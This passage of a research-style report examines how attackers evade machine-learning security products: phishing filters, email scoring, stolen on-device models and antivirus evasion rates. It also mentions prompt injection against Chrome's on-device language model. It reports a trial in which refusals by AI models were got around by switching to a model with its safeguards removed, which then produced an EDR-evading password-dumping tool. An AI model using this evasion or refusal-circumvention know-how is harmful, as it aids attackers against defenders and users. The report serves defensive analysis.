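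The older rule-based model was still in place and also flagged 20 of the 135 pages, which the researchers got past it with the method from 2016. The old model missed the other 115, so the image model had been catching many pages that its predecessor didn't, a real improvement against phishers who weren't trying to fool it. Evading the image model also took more work, because each page needed its own calculation, whereas the same few additions had worked on many pages against the old model.

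### Whether people notice

An altered phishing page that evades a filter is useful to an attacker only if it still fools the victim. Miao and colleagues showed 23 computer science students altered and original phishing pages, each for five seconds, and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly identified 34% of the altered pages, but they also saw something wrong with 33% of the unaltered ones.

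The near-identical figures suggest that the students were mostly guessing, but the two are not quite comparable. For an altered page, a student had to point to a changed area and to no unchanged one. For an original page, pointing anywhere counted as an error. Some students may have sensed that an altered page was odd but pointed to the wrong place, which the study would have counted as a failure to notice. But the students knew to look for alterations, unlike a person logging in to an email account.

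None of the three studies measured whether people would type a password into an altered page, or how long Google would take to add such a page to its lists by another route. That delay matters because the lists can block a page whatever the model's score. All three studies used real phishing pages altered for the research, so they contain no evidence that phishers make such changes. One reason phishers might not bother is that, in the 2020 figures, the rule-based model missed nine out of ten unaltered phishing sites.

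### The defences and their results

Liang and colleagues discussed several defences but tested none. Google could have chosen longer phrases as features, which are harder to guess letter by letter, but an attacker can take candidate phrases from real web pages. It could also have hidden the code or combined several models. The researchers expected each measure to slow an attacker but not stop the attack, because the attacker controls the computer the model runs on. They called protecting such models an open problem.

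Lei and colleagues proposed Pelican, a filter that runs before the model and compares each new page with phishing pages the model has recently caught. They reasoned that an evasive page is usually a slightly altered copy of one that was caught. An ordinary similarity measure divides the number of elements two pages share by the number that occur in either. If an attacker adds 100 invisible elements to a page with 100, the similarity drops to 50%, and one page in the experiment fell to 47% in this way. Pelican divides by the number of elements in the original page alone, so in the example the similarity stays at 100%.

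Pelican caught all 915 altered pages, three versions of each of the 305 originals, but the test compared each altered page with its own original. Lei and colleagues acknowledged that Pelican is weak against an attacker who perfects a page in private, using a copy of Chrome's model, because that attacker never has to show anybody the original. They also reported no test of how often Pelican would flag legitimate pages. Phishers often copy the code of the genuine login page, so the genuine page might closely resemble a phishing page in Pelican's store. The design checks a list of trusted sites first, which would protect large banks better than small businesses.

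Their second proposal was to remove the rules that helped attackers most. Some rules contained all the features of another, so adding one set of features triggered both. Without these overlapping rules, the black-box attack on the highest-scoring pages took 3,015 changes on average instead of 1,332. For pages just over the threshold, the number rose only from 212 to 221. The attacker's computer makes thousands of changes per second, so even the larger increase adds little time. Other rules shared no features with the rest, and altering only the features in these rules was enough to get every page past the filter. The researchers recommended removing these rules too, which caused no errors among the 305 phishing pages and 15,000 legitimate ones. They did not report an attack on the filter after removing them.

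Miao and colleagues tried two defences for the image model. They retrained it on 50 of their altered pages, and it then recognised all of the other 85. They also tried blurring the picture to remove small changes before the model processed it, and the model then recognised 92 of the 135. However, the researchers had made the 85 pages to fool the model as it was before retraining. A phisher could extract the new model from the next version of Chrome and repeat the calculation, which the researchers did not test. They also gave no false-positive figures for either defence. Retraining still helps a vendor if it makes old attack pages useless and updates arrive faster than attackers can adapt.

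Lei and colleagues made one suggestion that does not depend on secrecy, which was to rely less on words and more on features tied to a page's appearance or function. An attacker cannot change these features without spoiling the page. A fake login page, for example, needs a form but can omit almost any particular phrase.

### Language and vision models in browsers since 2025

Google and Microsoft have since added new models to their browsers to detect tech support scams rather than phishing. In these scams, a web page claims that the visitor's computer is infected and urges them to pay for help or hand over control of the machine. In *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) announced that Chrome 137 would use Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's large language model that runs on the user's computer. They wanted to run it there because the average malicious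 site exists for less than 10 minutes, so Google may never get to inspect it, and because some sites show Google's crawlers different content from what they show people.

Chrome runs the language model, Gemini Nano, only on pages that show certain behaviour typical of these scams, such as taking control of the keyboard. The model extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose, and Chrome sends these to Safe Browsing, which combines them with other information about the site to make the final decision. Only users who have chosen Chrome's Enhanced Protection setting get this check, but others benefit when Google adds the sites it finds to its blocklists. Google's release notes for business customers also list on-device scam detection on Android.

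A check on the user's computer still decides which pages reach the language model, so a page that avoids the triggering behaviour is never sent to it, just as a page scoring under 0.5 was never sent to Google's servers. But this check is probably harder to avoid, because tech support scams work by making people feel trapped, and a page that doesn't interfere with the keyboard is easier to close. The trigger resembles the features Lei and colleagues recommended, which an attacker cannot change without weakening the attack.

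The language model adds a new weakness because it reads text that the scammer wrote. One potential exploit that Bawa and colleagues name is prompt injection, in which text on a page contains instructions that the model may follow. They also name "timing bypass" without explaining it, but it presumably means showing the scam only after the model has examined the page. Google was working with researchers on solutions to both.

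Microsoft's Edge browser has a similar feature called Scareware blocker. According to Microsoft's *Stand up to scareware with scareware blocker*, its model uses computer vision to compare full-screen pages with thousands of sample scams and sends no images to the cloud. *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) reported that the feature was on by default on most Windows and Mac computers. The blocker works alongside SmartScreen, Microsoft's counterpart to Safe Browsing.

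One example from Microsoft's trial, chosen by the company, shows how much a delay in reporting can matter. A scam page that posed as the police and demanded payment had reached 30% of its targets before the first user reported it. When the scam returned on a new site, Microsoft's improved reporting system blocked it after it had reached 5%. Since Edge 142, released in November 2025, the local model can also alert SmartScreen as soon as it detects a suspicious page, without waiting for a user's report, though Microsoft initially left this setting off. If a page evaded the model, SmartScreen would still have to wait for a report.

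The figures for both browsers come from the companies that make them. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* describes Enhanced Protection as twice as safe as the standard setting, and Microsoft reported that its blocker protected users from scams hours or even days before they appeared on global lists. These figures describe ordinary scams, and none of the announcements gives results for pages designed to deceive the new models. The three studies of Chrome's older filter did test pages designed to deceive that filter.

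## How much the attacker could see of each product

Cylance's antivirus and Chrome's phishing filter both ran a model on the customer's computer, and researchers bypassed both after studying them in private. These cases suggest that commercial bypasses are possible because vendors ship the model to customers, and that vendors could prevent them by keeping their models on their own servers. Liang and colleagues pointed out that shipping a model is also dangerous because an input that fools it works against everyone who uses the product.

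Liang and colleagues thought that an attacker could often evade a server-side model just by sending it queries and studying the answers. A 2019 attack on a commercial email filter supports this view, because the attackers did not have the model.

### The scores in Proofpoint's returned emails

At the DerbyCon security conference in September 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security presented an attack on Email Protection, Proofpoint's email filtering product for companies. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes their code as a way to steal scored emails and train a "copy-cat model" on them.

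Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into each email's headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide, so that a customer's other systems could use the scores. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), outsiders could see the scores if a customer had left out a recommended setting. Without that setting, the filter passed on messages addressed to people who did not exist, and the customer's mail server returned them to their senders with the headers still attached. Senders could then read how the filter had scored their emails, although neither system had malfunctioned.

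PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's description of the case, describes what the researchers did next. From the several scores in the headers, they chose the one that seemed to reflect the filter's overall rating of an email. It usually ranged from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer messages. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring their order. They then used the network to find words that raised or lowered the score, and used the results to write malicious emails that the real filter scored more favourably.

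This was a transfer attack, but Pearce and Landers had a better substitute than Lei and colleagues, who tried pages made for Chrome's filter on Bitdefender's TrafficLight. Pearce and Landers trained their substitute on the target's own outputs, so it was more likely to share the target's weaknesses. It also helped that those outputs were detailed scores. A score with 999 possible values carries up to about ten bits of information, compared with at most one for a yes-or-no verdict, so it reveals the effect of a single word even when the verdict stays the same.

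It is less clear how many malicious emails the method could deliver. MITRE describes the researchers' emails as "going undetected by the system". NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker could build a copy and obtain better scores, but calls the delivery of malicious emails a "goal". None of these accounts gives a success rate.

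Proofpoint disputed the attack's practical effect. It wrote that the copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it handled only spam, not viruses or other malware. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes.

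Scoring by recipient is the strongest of these arguments, because an email that gets past one person's filter may not get past another's, and the attacker loses the advantage of a single model shared by all customers. An interim score that is "not used directly" may still contribute to the final one. Frequent rule updates would make the copy useless only if they also changed how the engine scored ordinary words.

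Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. It listed a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it counted the leaked scores as harm but not the possibility of a malicious email getting through. It also listed the report as confirmed and noted that working attack code existed. The evidence for the extraction is therefore good, but the evidence for successful evasion comes mainly from the researchers' account.

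Proofpoint did not say whether the engine ran on its own servers or on customers' equipment. The published attack needed only email, so the researchers had no more access to the model than if it had run on a vendor's server. The recommended fix was to reject messages to unknown recipients before they reached the customer's mail server. Customers could also stop the filter from writing the scores into headers, which Proofpoint said did not affect detection. Both measures leave the model unchanged, which fits the advice in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should look first at the system around a model.

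### How phone apps protect their models

Phone apps provide the best figures on how exposed on-device models are, because researchers can download them by the thousand. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found machine-learning models in 1,468 of them. They identified encrypted models by measuring how random each file looked, since encrypted data is almost indistinguishable from random data.

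In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone could obtain them by downloading and unpacking the app. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 (about 65%) were not encrypted. (The paper's figure of 77% does not match its counts.) On Google Play, 26% of the machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. Part of the reason may be that many developers license their models instead of training them. Among the frameworks, the one from SenseTime, a Chinese supplier of face recognition software, had the highest rate of encryption.

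Sun and colleagues then tried to recover encrypted models from 82 apps. They ran each app on their own phone and used a simple tool to copy the model from memory after the app had decrypted it. Many apps never reached the decryption step, for example because they required a local bank account. The researchers started the function that used the model in 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of them. That is 62%, although the paper gives 66%, a figure that later papers repeat.

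Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for encrypted apps in general. The researchers preferred apps that looked easy, which raises the success rate, but they limited themselves to two hours per app and deliberately used simple methods, which lowers it. An attacker who wanted one particular model could spend weeks on it, and a local criminal would probably have a bank account.

Because apps share models, a successful attack on one app can affect others. The 18 apps used the same models and protection as other apps, bringing the total affected to 347. One model for liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. An attacker targeting a well-defended banking app could therefore look for the same model in an app that is easier to run.

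Many of the models performed security functions. Sun and colleagues found liveness detection in 872 of the apps, though they inferred this from names in the software libraries, and some apps may include the function without using it. Among apps that sent data to models run by Google, Amazon and Baidu, they found none that did so for a security-critical purpose. Developers apparently preferred to run such checks on the phone, where they are fast and need no connection.

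One of the 18 apps detected malware, like Cylance's product. Its developer had left the model unencrypted but encrypted the list of its more than a thousand features, which included the permissions an app requests. Without the list, someone who stole the model would not know what inputs to give it. The researchers recovered the list from memory too, since the app had to decrypt it before use.

Sun and colleagues argue that stolen models help attackers evade face checks and malware detection, but they did not attack any product with the models they recovered. The signs of misuse they found were commercial. In 60 cases, apps from different companies shared one model licence, which they considered a likely sign of illegal use. In one of these cases, 12 companies shared a licence. The supplier Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence, so a company could save a lot by stealing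 one.

The researchers contacted 12 vendors and received five replies. One vendor had not known that its models could leak, and another had not known what harm a leak could do. Two had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for better hardware. The fifth, which already encrypted its models, began work on stronger protection.

### Later studies of model theft from apps

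Later research has confirmed that models are easy to take from app packages, but has also found more difficulties. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study of more than 200,000 Android apps that yielded 16,500 models. Extraction from the app packages succeeded for about 49% of all models and 34% of unique ones. Methods that read memory or used side channels (indirect signals a device gives off while computing) worked in test conditions but often failed on real apps.

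*THEMIS* (2025), a paper about marking models so that owners can prove theft, reports a similar problem. In a small trial on real apps, an established method of copying models from memory failed for nearly half of the encrypted models, partly because developers can write their own decryption routines, which a tool that looks for familiar ones misses. The researchers then tracked what the apps did while using their models, which takes more work.

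Attackers can sometimes use a model without understanding it. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that a tool named DeMistify takes models from apps and reuses the surrounding code to run them, which worked for 82.73% of the models. *NeuroDeX* also describes research that matched models in Android apps with public ones from TensorFlow Hub, an online library, and based attacks on the comparison. If a developer has adapted a public model, an attacker can study the original without extracting anything.

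### Why encryption and hashing only slow an attacker down

Encryption cannot reliably hide an on-device model, because the attacker may also be the customer whose device decrypts it. Even if a vendor hides the key better than Cylance did, an ordinary processor needs the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, and the attacker can read them there.

Extra layers of encryption do not keep decrypted models out of memory. Sun and colleagues examined a loan app whose developer had encrypted each model, packed the results into one file and encrypted that file again, and they still found the decrypted models in memory. They also noticed that most apps did not erase a model from memory after using it, which gave an attacker more time to copy it. Erasing it promptly would shorten that time but could not eliminate it.

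Cylance and Google hashed their features, which protects them from an attacker who only reads memory, because the product never has to reverse a hash. An attacker can still identify features by guessing them, as the work on Chrome showed, and hashing doesn't hide how each feature affects the score.

These measures offer some protection. An attacker needs only a download to get an unencrypted model. Sun and colleagues took from less than an hour to several hours to extract an encrypted one, and they failed with 11 of the 29. A thief who wants many models will skip the difficult ones, but someone who wants to defeat one widely used antivirus has to do the work only once per version.

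Secure hardware, a part of the processor that even the device's owner cannot read, could in principle keep the weights hidden. Sun and colleagues consider it the most promising approach, but they found that 54% of the machine-learning apps used the phone's graphics processor for speed, and secure hardware could not easily use that processor. Even with the weights hidden, the attacker would still have a working detector. If it returned a score for any file, the attacker could still run the experiment that Ashkenazy and Zini ran on Cylance's scoring component.

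### The cases compared

The table adds four cases from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue to those already described. In two, the security companies Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks attacked their own detectors. In the other two, real attackers altered company logos on phishing pages or took over the camera signal in a face check.

| Case | What the attacker had | How they got it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
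| Cylance antivirus, 2019 | The product, including the model and its scores | Downloaded it | 340 of 384 malicious files passed |
| Chrome's rule-based filter, 2016 | The weights and most of the features | Read them from memory and guessed the hashed features | 100 of 100 phishing pages passed |
| Chrome's rule-based filter, 2020 | At minimum, the score after each change | Modified their own copy of the browser | 305 of 305 pages passed |
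| Chrome's image model, 2023 | The model | Copied it from memory | 135 of 135 pages passed |
| TrafficLight, 2020 | Verdicts only | Tried pages made for Chrome's filter | Up to 26 of 32 pages passed |
| Proofpoint email filter, 2019 | Scores | Read them in returned emails | Better scores; number of emails delivered unknown |
| Kaspersky's cloud model, 2021 | The features, but not the model | Worked for the vendor; the product computes features on the user's computer | Most altered malware passed |
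| Palo Alto Networks' traffic detector, 2020 | A substitute model and answers to queries | Worked for the vendor; followed published research | The model missed the altered traffic |
| Phishing pages with altered logos, 2022 | Unknown, probably verdicts at most | Unknown | One model failed, but other components caught the pages |
| Shanghai tax office's face check, from 2018 | Control of the camera signal | Took over the camera input | The check accepted the impostors |

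Attackers succeeded at every level of knowledge in the table, so a bypass does not require the vendor to ship the model. Shipping the model does seem to explain how consistently attacks succeeded. Attacks never failed against Chrome's filter, which researchers could test in private, but often failed against TrafficLight, where they could only try finished pages.

The table cannot show how much safer a server-side model is, because researchers choose products they can obtain, as Ashkenazy did with Cylance, and failed attempts are rarely published. The two vendor tests have the opposite problem, because the testers may have known things an outsider would not. Palo Alto Networks' team, for instance, trained its substitute on data similar to that behind the company's own product. MITRE's summary also leaves some doubt about whether the queries went to the product's model or to the substitute.

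Most of the cases are better explained more broadly, by whether the attacker could try many versions of an input, learn something from each attempt and avoid alerting the vendor. An on-device model allows all three, but a leak can too. Pearce and Landers had to send real emails to collect their scores, and a watchful customer might have noticed a stream of messages to people who did not exist. Once they had trained the copy, they could test words in private as often as they liked.

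The phishing pages with altered logos fooled the model that compared logos, but other parts of the system flagged them. An attacker who saw only that a page had been blocked would not have known that the altered logo had worked, and might have abandoned it.

Moving a model to a server therefore helps only if the vendor also controls what the server reveals, because a criminal can buy a cloud-based product as easily as a desktop one and submit files as an ordinary customer. On a server, the vendor can limit the number of queries, look for suspicious series of similar files and return verdicts instead of scores. It cannot enforce these measures on a machine that belongs to the attacker, or use them for a customer whose computer is offline.

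The Shanghai case fits neither explanation. The attackers replaced the picture before it reached the model, and nothing in MITRE's summary indicates that they had studied or tested the model beforehand. They needed to control the device that supplied the picture, and they would have controlled it wherever the model ran.

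## Laboratory tests of machine-made malware against commercial products

Some researchers have tested several antivirus products at once, rather than studying one product closely as those who defeated Cylance's antivirus and Chrome's phishing filter did. They use a program to alter hundreds of malicious files, then scan the altered files with each product and count how many go undetected. The program receives only the products' verdicts, so these are black-box attacks. In tests published between 2018 and 2024, the share of altered files that went undetected ranged from about one in ten to almost four in five, depending on the product. These figures are hard to compare because the researchers used different files and changes, and most tested only part of each product.

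### Ten random changes

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, tested four commercial antivirus products and two machine-learning models they had trained themselves. One model used short byte sequences as features. The other, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and two of the researchers had helped design it.

The researchers took 1,000 malicious Windows programs and made small random changes that should not affect what the programs do. They scanned each file again after every change and stopped when the detector no longer flagged it or after ten changes. The first two columns of figures below come from the full test set of about 80,000 files, half of them clean.

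| Detector | Clean files wrongly flagged | Malware missed before any change | Files that got past only after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-sequence model | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3 of 1,000 |
| MalConv | 9.3% | 2.8% | 20 of 1,000 |
| AV1 | 5.7% | 0.5% | 783 of 1,000 |
| AV2 | 0.6% | 35.1% | Between 215 and 783 of 1,000 |
| AV3 | 1.5% | 19.5% | 130 of 1,000 |
| AV4 | About 6% | 8.1% | 215 of 1,000 |

AV1 caught almost all the unaltered malware but missed most of it after trivial changes. It had probably memorised the original files, since the malware was old and the vendors had likely seen it before. A high detection rate on known malware is therefore weak evidence that a product will detect altered copies.

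The last column can also mislead without the one before it, because AV3 missed far more files than AV4 before the changes. If the 1,000 files were typical of the full set, AV3 missed about 325 in total (195 before the changes and 130 after) and AV4 missed about 296, although AV3 looks more resistant to the changes in the last column.

Fleshman and colleagues concluded that learned models can resist alteration better than antivirus products. But both of their models wrongly flagged 8% to 9% of clean files, which no vendor could accept. A threshold low enough to flag that many clean files also makes a model hard to evade, because an attacker has to lower a file's score a long way before it passes. Ling, Wu and colleagues measured this effect on another copy of MalConv in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024). Their attack succeeded on 34% of the malware when the threshold allowed 1% false positives,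 and on 97% when it allowed 0.1%.

Fleshman and colleagues also overwrote up to 2 kilobytes of each malicious file with bytes from clean programs. Their models still detected nearly all of the files, which the researchers took as a sign that adding harmless bytes is not enough to fool a learned model. However, the game text that fooled Cylance's model a year later was much longer and contained many strings that the model recognised. Fleshman and colleagues had deliberately left out products advertised as based mainly on machine learning, so their test did not cover products like Cylance's.

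### Products without names

Fleshman and colleagues called the products AV1 to AV4 because the licence agreements barred naming them in a published comparison. Similar terms kept them from using VirusTotal. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested four malware detectors for an organisation deciding what to buy. The vendors supplied licences on condition that the products stay anonymous.

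Because of these terms, customers cannot find out whether they own the product that missed 783 files, and outsiders cannot check whether its vendor has since improved it. Researchers also cannot combine the studies, because AV1 in one may be a different product from AV1 in another. Ling and colleagues did name their five products, so theirs are the only figures in this section that readers can match to particular antivirus software.

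### Counting detections on VirusTotal

Some researchers avoid naming products by reporting only how many of VirusTotal's engines detect a file. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) does this for files altered to fool the researchers' own model. Three of the five researchers worked for Endgame, a security company that competed with the makers of many of those engines.

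The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The program changed malicious files and received a reward when a file got past the researchers' model. In a transfer attack, the researchers then uploaded altered files to VirusTotal to see whether the files also fooled its 65 engines. They used four groups of malware and held back 200 files in each for testing. In the most general group, the median number of engines that detected a file fell from 54 to 26.

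The researchers also altered files at random, and the median in the same group fell from 54 to 16. Across the four groups, random changes did about as well as the trained program. Fleshman and colleagues had likewise found that reinforcement learning did not change their results. Many of VirusTotal's engines were apparently sensitive to almost any change, so the training had little to do with the fall.

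In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) altered one copy of the Petya ransomware until it fooled a model on their own computer, then uploaded it to VirusTotal. The number of engines that detected it fell from 59 to 40. All three belonged to the company Pluribus One, which Biggio and Roli had co-founded. They presented the file as a single illustration and did not compare it with a randomly altered copy, so the drop cannot be credited to their method.

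The count also doesn't measure a customer's risk, since a customer usually has one antivirus product and needs to know whether that one works. VirusTotal warns that its engines differ from the products of the same name, and some measurements support this. Bridges and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues that compared 36 desktop products with their VirusTotal versions. On average, the VirusTotal versions caught more malware and raised more false alarms. A VirusTotal count therefore can't simply be converted into a success rate against full products.

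### Searches that learn from the product

Two later studies attacked the products directly. *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested three leading antivirus products, again without naming them. Three of the six researchers worked for the antivirus company Avast, and readers cannot tell whether its product was among those tested.

The program did not know in advance how likely each possible change to a file was to help it evade detection. It favored the changes that had worked most often while still trying the others, a standard approach to what statisticians call the multi-armed bandit problem. When an altered file evaded detection, the program removed the changes one by one to find which had mattered, and credited only those. Earlier programs had credited every change in a successful file, including useless ones.

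On 1,000 malicious files, the evasion rate was between 32% and 48%, depending on the product. The rate covers only files that the product had detected before the changes, which was probably most of them, because the researchers had chosen malware that more than 80% of VirusTotal's engines recognised. Choosing at random from the same set of changes lowered the rate by 8 to 9 percentage points against two products and made little difference against the third, so most of the successes came from the changes themselves rather than from learning which ones to use.

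The program did much better against two research models, evading MalConv with 98% of files and a tree-based model with 74%. More than 80% of the files that fooled one of these models also fooled the other, but fewer than 7% carried over between the research models and the commercial products. A high success rate against a published model is therefore a poor predictor of success against a commercial product.

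Ling and colleagues built MalGuise, a tool that alters a program's control-flow graph, a map of which blocks of code can follow which. It adds code that has no effect and, at the same time, reroutes the path between blocks. It chooses where to make these changes with a search method also used in computer Go. The researchers listed Chinese research institutes as their affiliations and shared their code only with verified academic researchers.

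They tested the tool on 1,000 malicious files and also tried each kind of change alone. The percentages again cover only files the product detected before the changes.

| Product | Both kinds of change | Rerouting only | Added code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender ATP | 70.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| McAfee | 48.8% | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Comodo | 36.0% | 33.4% | 31.0% |
| ClamAV | 31.9% | 29.8% | 27.2% |
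| Kaspersky | 11.3% | 6.1% | 4.2% |

A tuned version of the tool raised the rate for Defender ATP, Microsoft's EDR product now called Defender for Endpoint, to 75%. It raised the rate for each of the other products by less than four percentage points. Ling and colleagues call all five products commercial, although ClamAV is open source.

The two right-hand columns suggest why the products failed. Against two research models that analyse control-flow graphs, each kind of change alone succeeded less than 5% of the time, while both together succeeded on at least 97% of files. Against McAfee, Comodo and ClamAV, one kind alone did nearly as well as both, and in more than 94% of the successful files the tool had altered only one block of code. These three products seem to have missed files because the files had changed at all, as signature matching would. By contrast, most of the files that got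 past Defender needed two or more altered blocks, so the search probably had to work against something more like a learned model.

Other published rates are as high. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) mentions a reinforcement-learning study that reported 70% against a commercial antivirus.

### When the altered file runs

These rates are for scans of files at rest. In a real attack, the altered file must also run and do its damage before another part of the product stops it.

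Some of the altered files may not have worked. Anderson and colleagues assumed that their changes would not break the files, but when they checked ten altered files, two did not run properly. Song and colleagues tested Anderson's software on 50 malicious files. After a single change, only 93 of 253 altered files behaved as before, compared with 217 of 225 files altered by their own software. Fleshman and colleagues used most of the changes Anderson's team had devised. If they also used Anderson's software, as seems likely, their counts may include many broken files that could not have harmed anyone.

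Ling and colleagues checked their files by running samples in a sandbox and comparing each program's requests to Windows before and after the changes. More than 91% matched. They ran this check on files that had fooled the research models, so the figure could differ for files that got past the commercial products.

Song and colleagues also tested complete products. They altered 30 ransomware files until they passed the products' file scans, then ran them. Two of the three products blocked the files when they ran. The third blocked none of them, and the ransomware encrypted the test computer's files and displayed its demand for payment. The online version of the third product, which relied heavily on the vendor's cloud service, detected every file.

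The test was small, with thirty files and three products, but it is the only study here that compares a scan with the full product on the same altered malware. Files that evaded the scanner usually did not evade the full product, and the one serious failure depended on the computer being offline. Ling and colleagues expect a similar limit for MalGuise, which does not change a program's behaviour and so should not affect a detector that monitors behaviour. Defender for Endpoint does monitor behaviour, so the 70.6% does not mean that seven in ten of these files would have succeeded on a company's computer.

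Song and colleagues suggest that vendors may tolerate such fragile scanners because the behaviour engine can catch the altered files anyway, and because simple features help keep false positives low. The researchers also thought that real criminals probably used other techniques, which vendors would deal with first.

### The ordinary miss rate

How much an attacker gains by altering malware also depends on how much unaltered malware the product misses. Bridges and colleagues, seven of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tried to measure this with funding from the US Department of Defense. They sent 2,554 malicious and 982 clean files through an isolated network protected by four commercial detectors. Two ran on the computers and two inspected network traffic. The vendors described three of the four as based on machine learning.

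Each detector caught between 34% and 55% of the malware. The sample included 403 newly made Windows programs that no vendor should have seen. The signature-only detector caught 3.5% of these, and the three learning-based detectors caught 40%, 49% and 55%.

Two features of the test probably raised the miss rates. The network had no internet connection, so the researchers left out products that depend on the cloud, and cloud access had determined one product's result in the ransomware test. They also included many files other than ordinary programs. One learning-based detector missed every Office and PDF document but caught about 82% of the 800 ordinary Windows programs. The 82% figure is the fairer comparison for the attacks described above, which all used Windows programs.

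Commercial testers report far higher detection rates. In a later version of their paper, Bridges and colleagues cite an April 2022 AV-TEST evaluation that found an industry average detection rate of 99.8% for new malware. Bridges and colleagues suspect that such tests are too easy. Their result and AV-TEST's may both be accurate for the files used, but the gap between them greatly affects how to interpret an evasion rate.

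Suppose that a product misses a share m of unaltered malware, and that alteration works on a share a of what it would otherwise catch. The total share that gets through is then:

m + (1 − m) × a

The same evasion rate could mean a collapse in protection or a modest worsening, depending on how much malware the product normally misses. At a rate of 40%, near the middle of the range that Song and colleagues found, a product that normally misses 0.2% of malware would miss about 40% after alteration, or 200 times as much. A product that normally misses 45% would miss 67%, about one and a half times as much.

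Even the best detector in the Oak Ridge test missed 45% of the newly made programs, so a criminal who wrote or bought new malware might have done as well as one who altered old malware. Altering old malware takes less work, because a program can alter thousands of files without anyone understanding the code.

### What a low success rate is worth

Kaspersky's 11.3% was the best result among the products Ling and colleagues tested. It would be excellent protection against an attacker who had to try each file on a victim, but not against one who could test files privately first, as in the Cylance case.

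At a success rate of 11.3% per program, an attacker needs to try about nine different programs on average to find one that works. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one success among 20 programs would be 1 − 0.887²⁰, or about 91%. The low rate is therefore a small obstacle for a criminal who has 20 password stealers and needs any one of them to work, but a larger one for an attacker who needs a particular program. The 11.3% figure counts programs for which a whole search succeeded, so repeating a failed search on the same program may not help.

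Private testing also depends on keeping the files from the vendor. Song and colleagues did not upload altered malware to VirusTotal because many vendors retrain their models on files from the site. Fleshman and colleagues switched off the cloud features of their four products to protect their own files. An attacker could do the same, and some malware operators already do in their own test laboratories. But a test without the cloud may leave out protection that the victim has. The 30 ransomware files that defeated the offline version of one product would have passed a criminal's private test and then failed against any customer connected to the internet.

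### A tool written by a language model

Large language models can write malware as well as alter it. *Bypassing EDR with Local AI* (Zhang, September 2026) describes an attempt to have a model write a tool that copies passwords from a Windows computer's memory, as Mimikatz does. Zhang's employer, Project Black, sells penetration testing, in which customers pay to have their own systems attacked, so the trial also advertises the company's skills.

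Anthropic's Claude models refused the request, although the company had approved Zhang's account for its programme for verified security work. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote a working tool, but EDR software detected it, and the model refused to make the tool stealthier. Zhang then used his company's hardware to run an openly available model from which other users had removed the safeguards. This model revised the tool without detailed instructions, and neither of the two EDR products in the company's laboratory detected the new version. Zhang estimated that the computing cost about $5.

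Zhang tried one tool on two unnamed products, so the trial gives no success rate. Zhang did not test whether arbitrary changes would also have worked, as they often did in the 2018 studies. The tool also needs administrator rights, so an attacker must already control the computer. In one respect, however, the trial was more realistic than most earlier tests, because Zhang ran the tool while complete EDR products were monitoring the computers. On one of the two computers, the product's console still showed an earlier test alert, so its alerts had been working.

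The trial does not show that the language model fooled a machine-learning detector. Zhang could see only that no alert appeared, not which parts of the EDR products had missed the tool. The model had no access to either product and received no scores from them. It wrote code based on general information about what security software looks for, and the revised tool may have passed simply because it was new.

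## Security companies attacking their own detectors

Zhang could not tell which part of the EDR products had missed his tool. A vendor testing its own detector can find the part that failed, because it has the model, the training data and the exact score of every file. Several companies have published such tests. Some attacked the model inside the product, while others trained a similar model and attacked that.

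### Kaspersky's malware network

In 2021, Kaspersky published attacks on a neural network it had built to resemble the one in its product. The company trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, and set the threshold so that the network would wrongly flag one clean file in 100,000. At this setting, the network detected about 60% of the test malware.

The testers began with a white-box attack. They followed the network's gradients and allowed only additions that leave the existing program intact, so that it should still run. About 89% of the malware the network had detected now got past it, which raised its total miss rate from 40% to about 93%.

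Adding text alone was enough for 80% of the files, and altering only the byte statistics of the added parts was enough for 73%. As with Cylance, strings common in legitimate programs lowered the score.

Kaspersky also looked for a universal bypass. It averaged all the successful additions into one block and added that to every file, but only 17% of the files got through. Using several blocks, each averaged from a group of similar additions, raised the figure to between 25% and 30%. Kaspersky concluded that this version of the network had no universal weakness of this kind. The test is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the average of many successful additions may not work itself. Ashkenazy and Zini, by contrast, found their block of text by following a clue about a particular game.

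The grey-box attack matters more for products that keep the model on a server. Kaspersky assumed that the customer's computer calculates the features and sends them to the cloud, so an attacker can learn how the features work and see the product's verdicts, but not the model. The testers trained substitute models of different designs on new files, using verdicts from the network or the complete product as labels. Files prepared against the substitutes fooled the original network about as often as in the white-box attack, and sometimes more often, but took more steps to prepare. Keeping the model on a server gave little protection against attackers who could still scan any file they liked.

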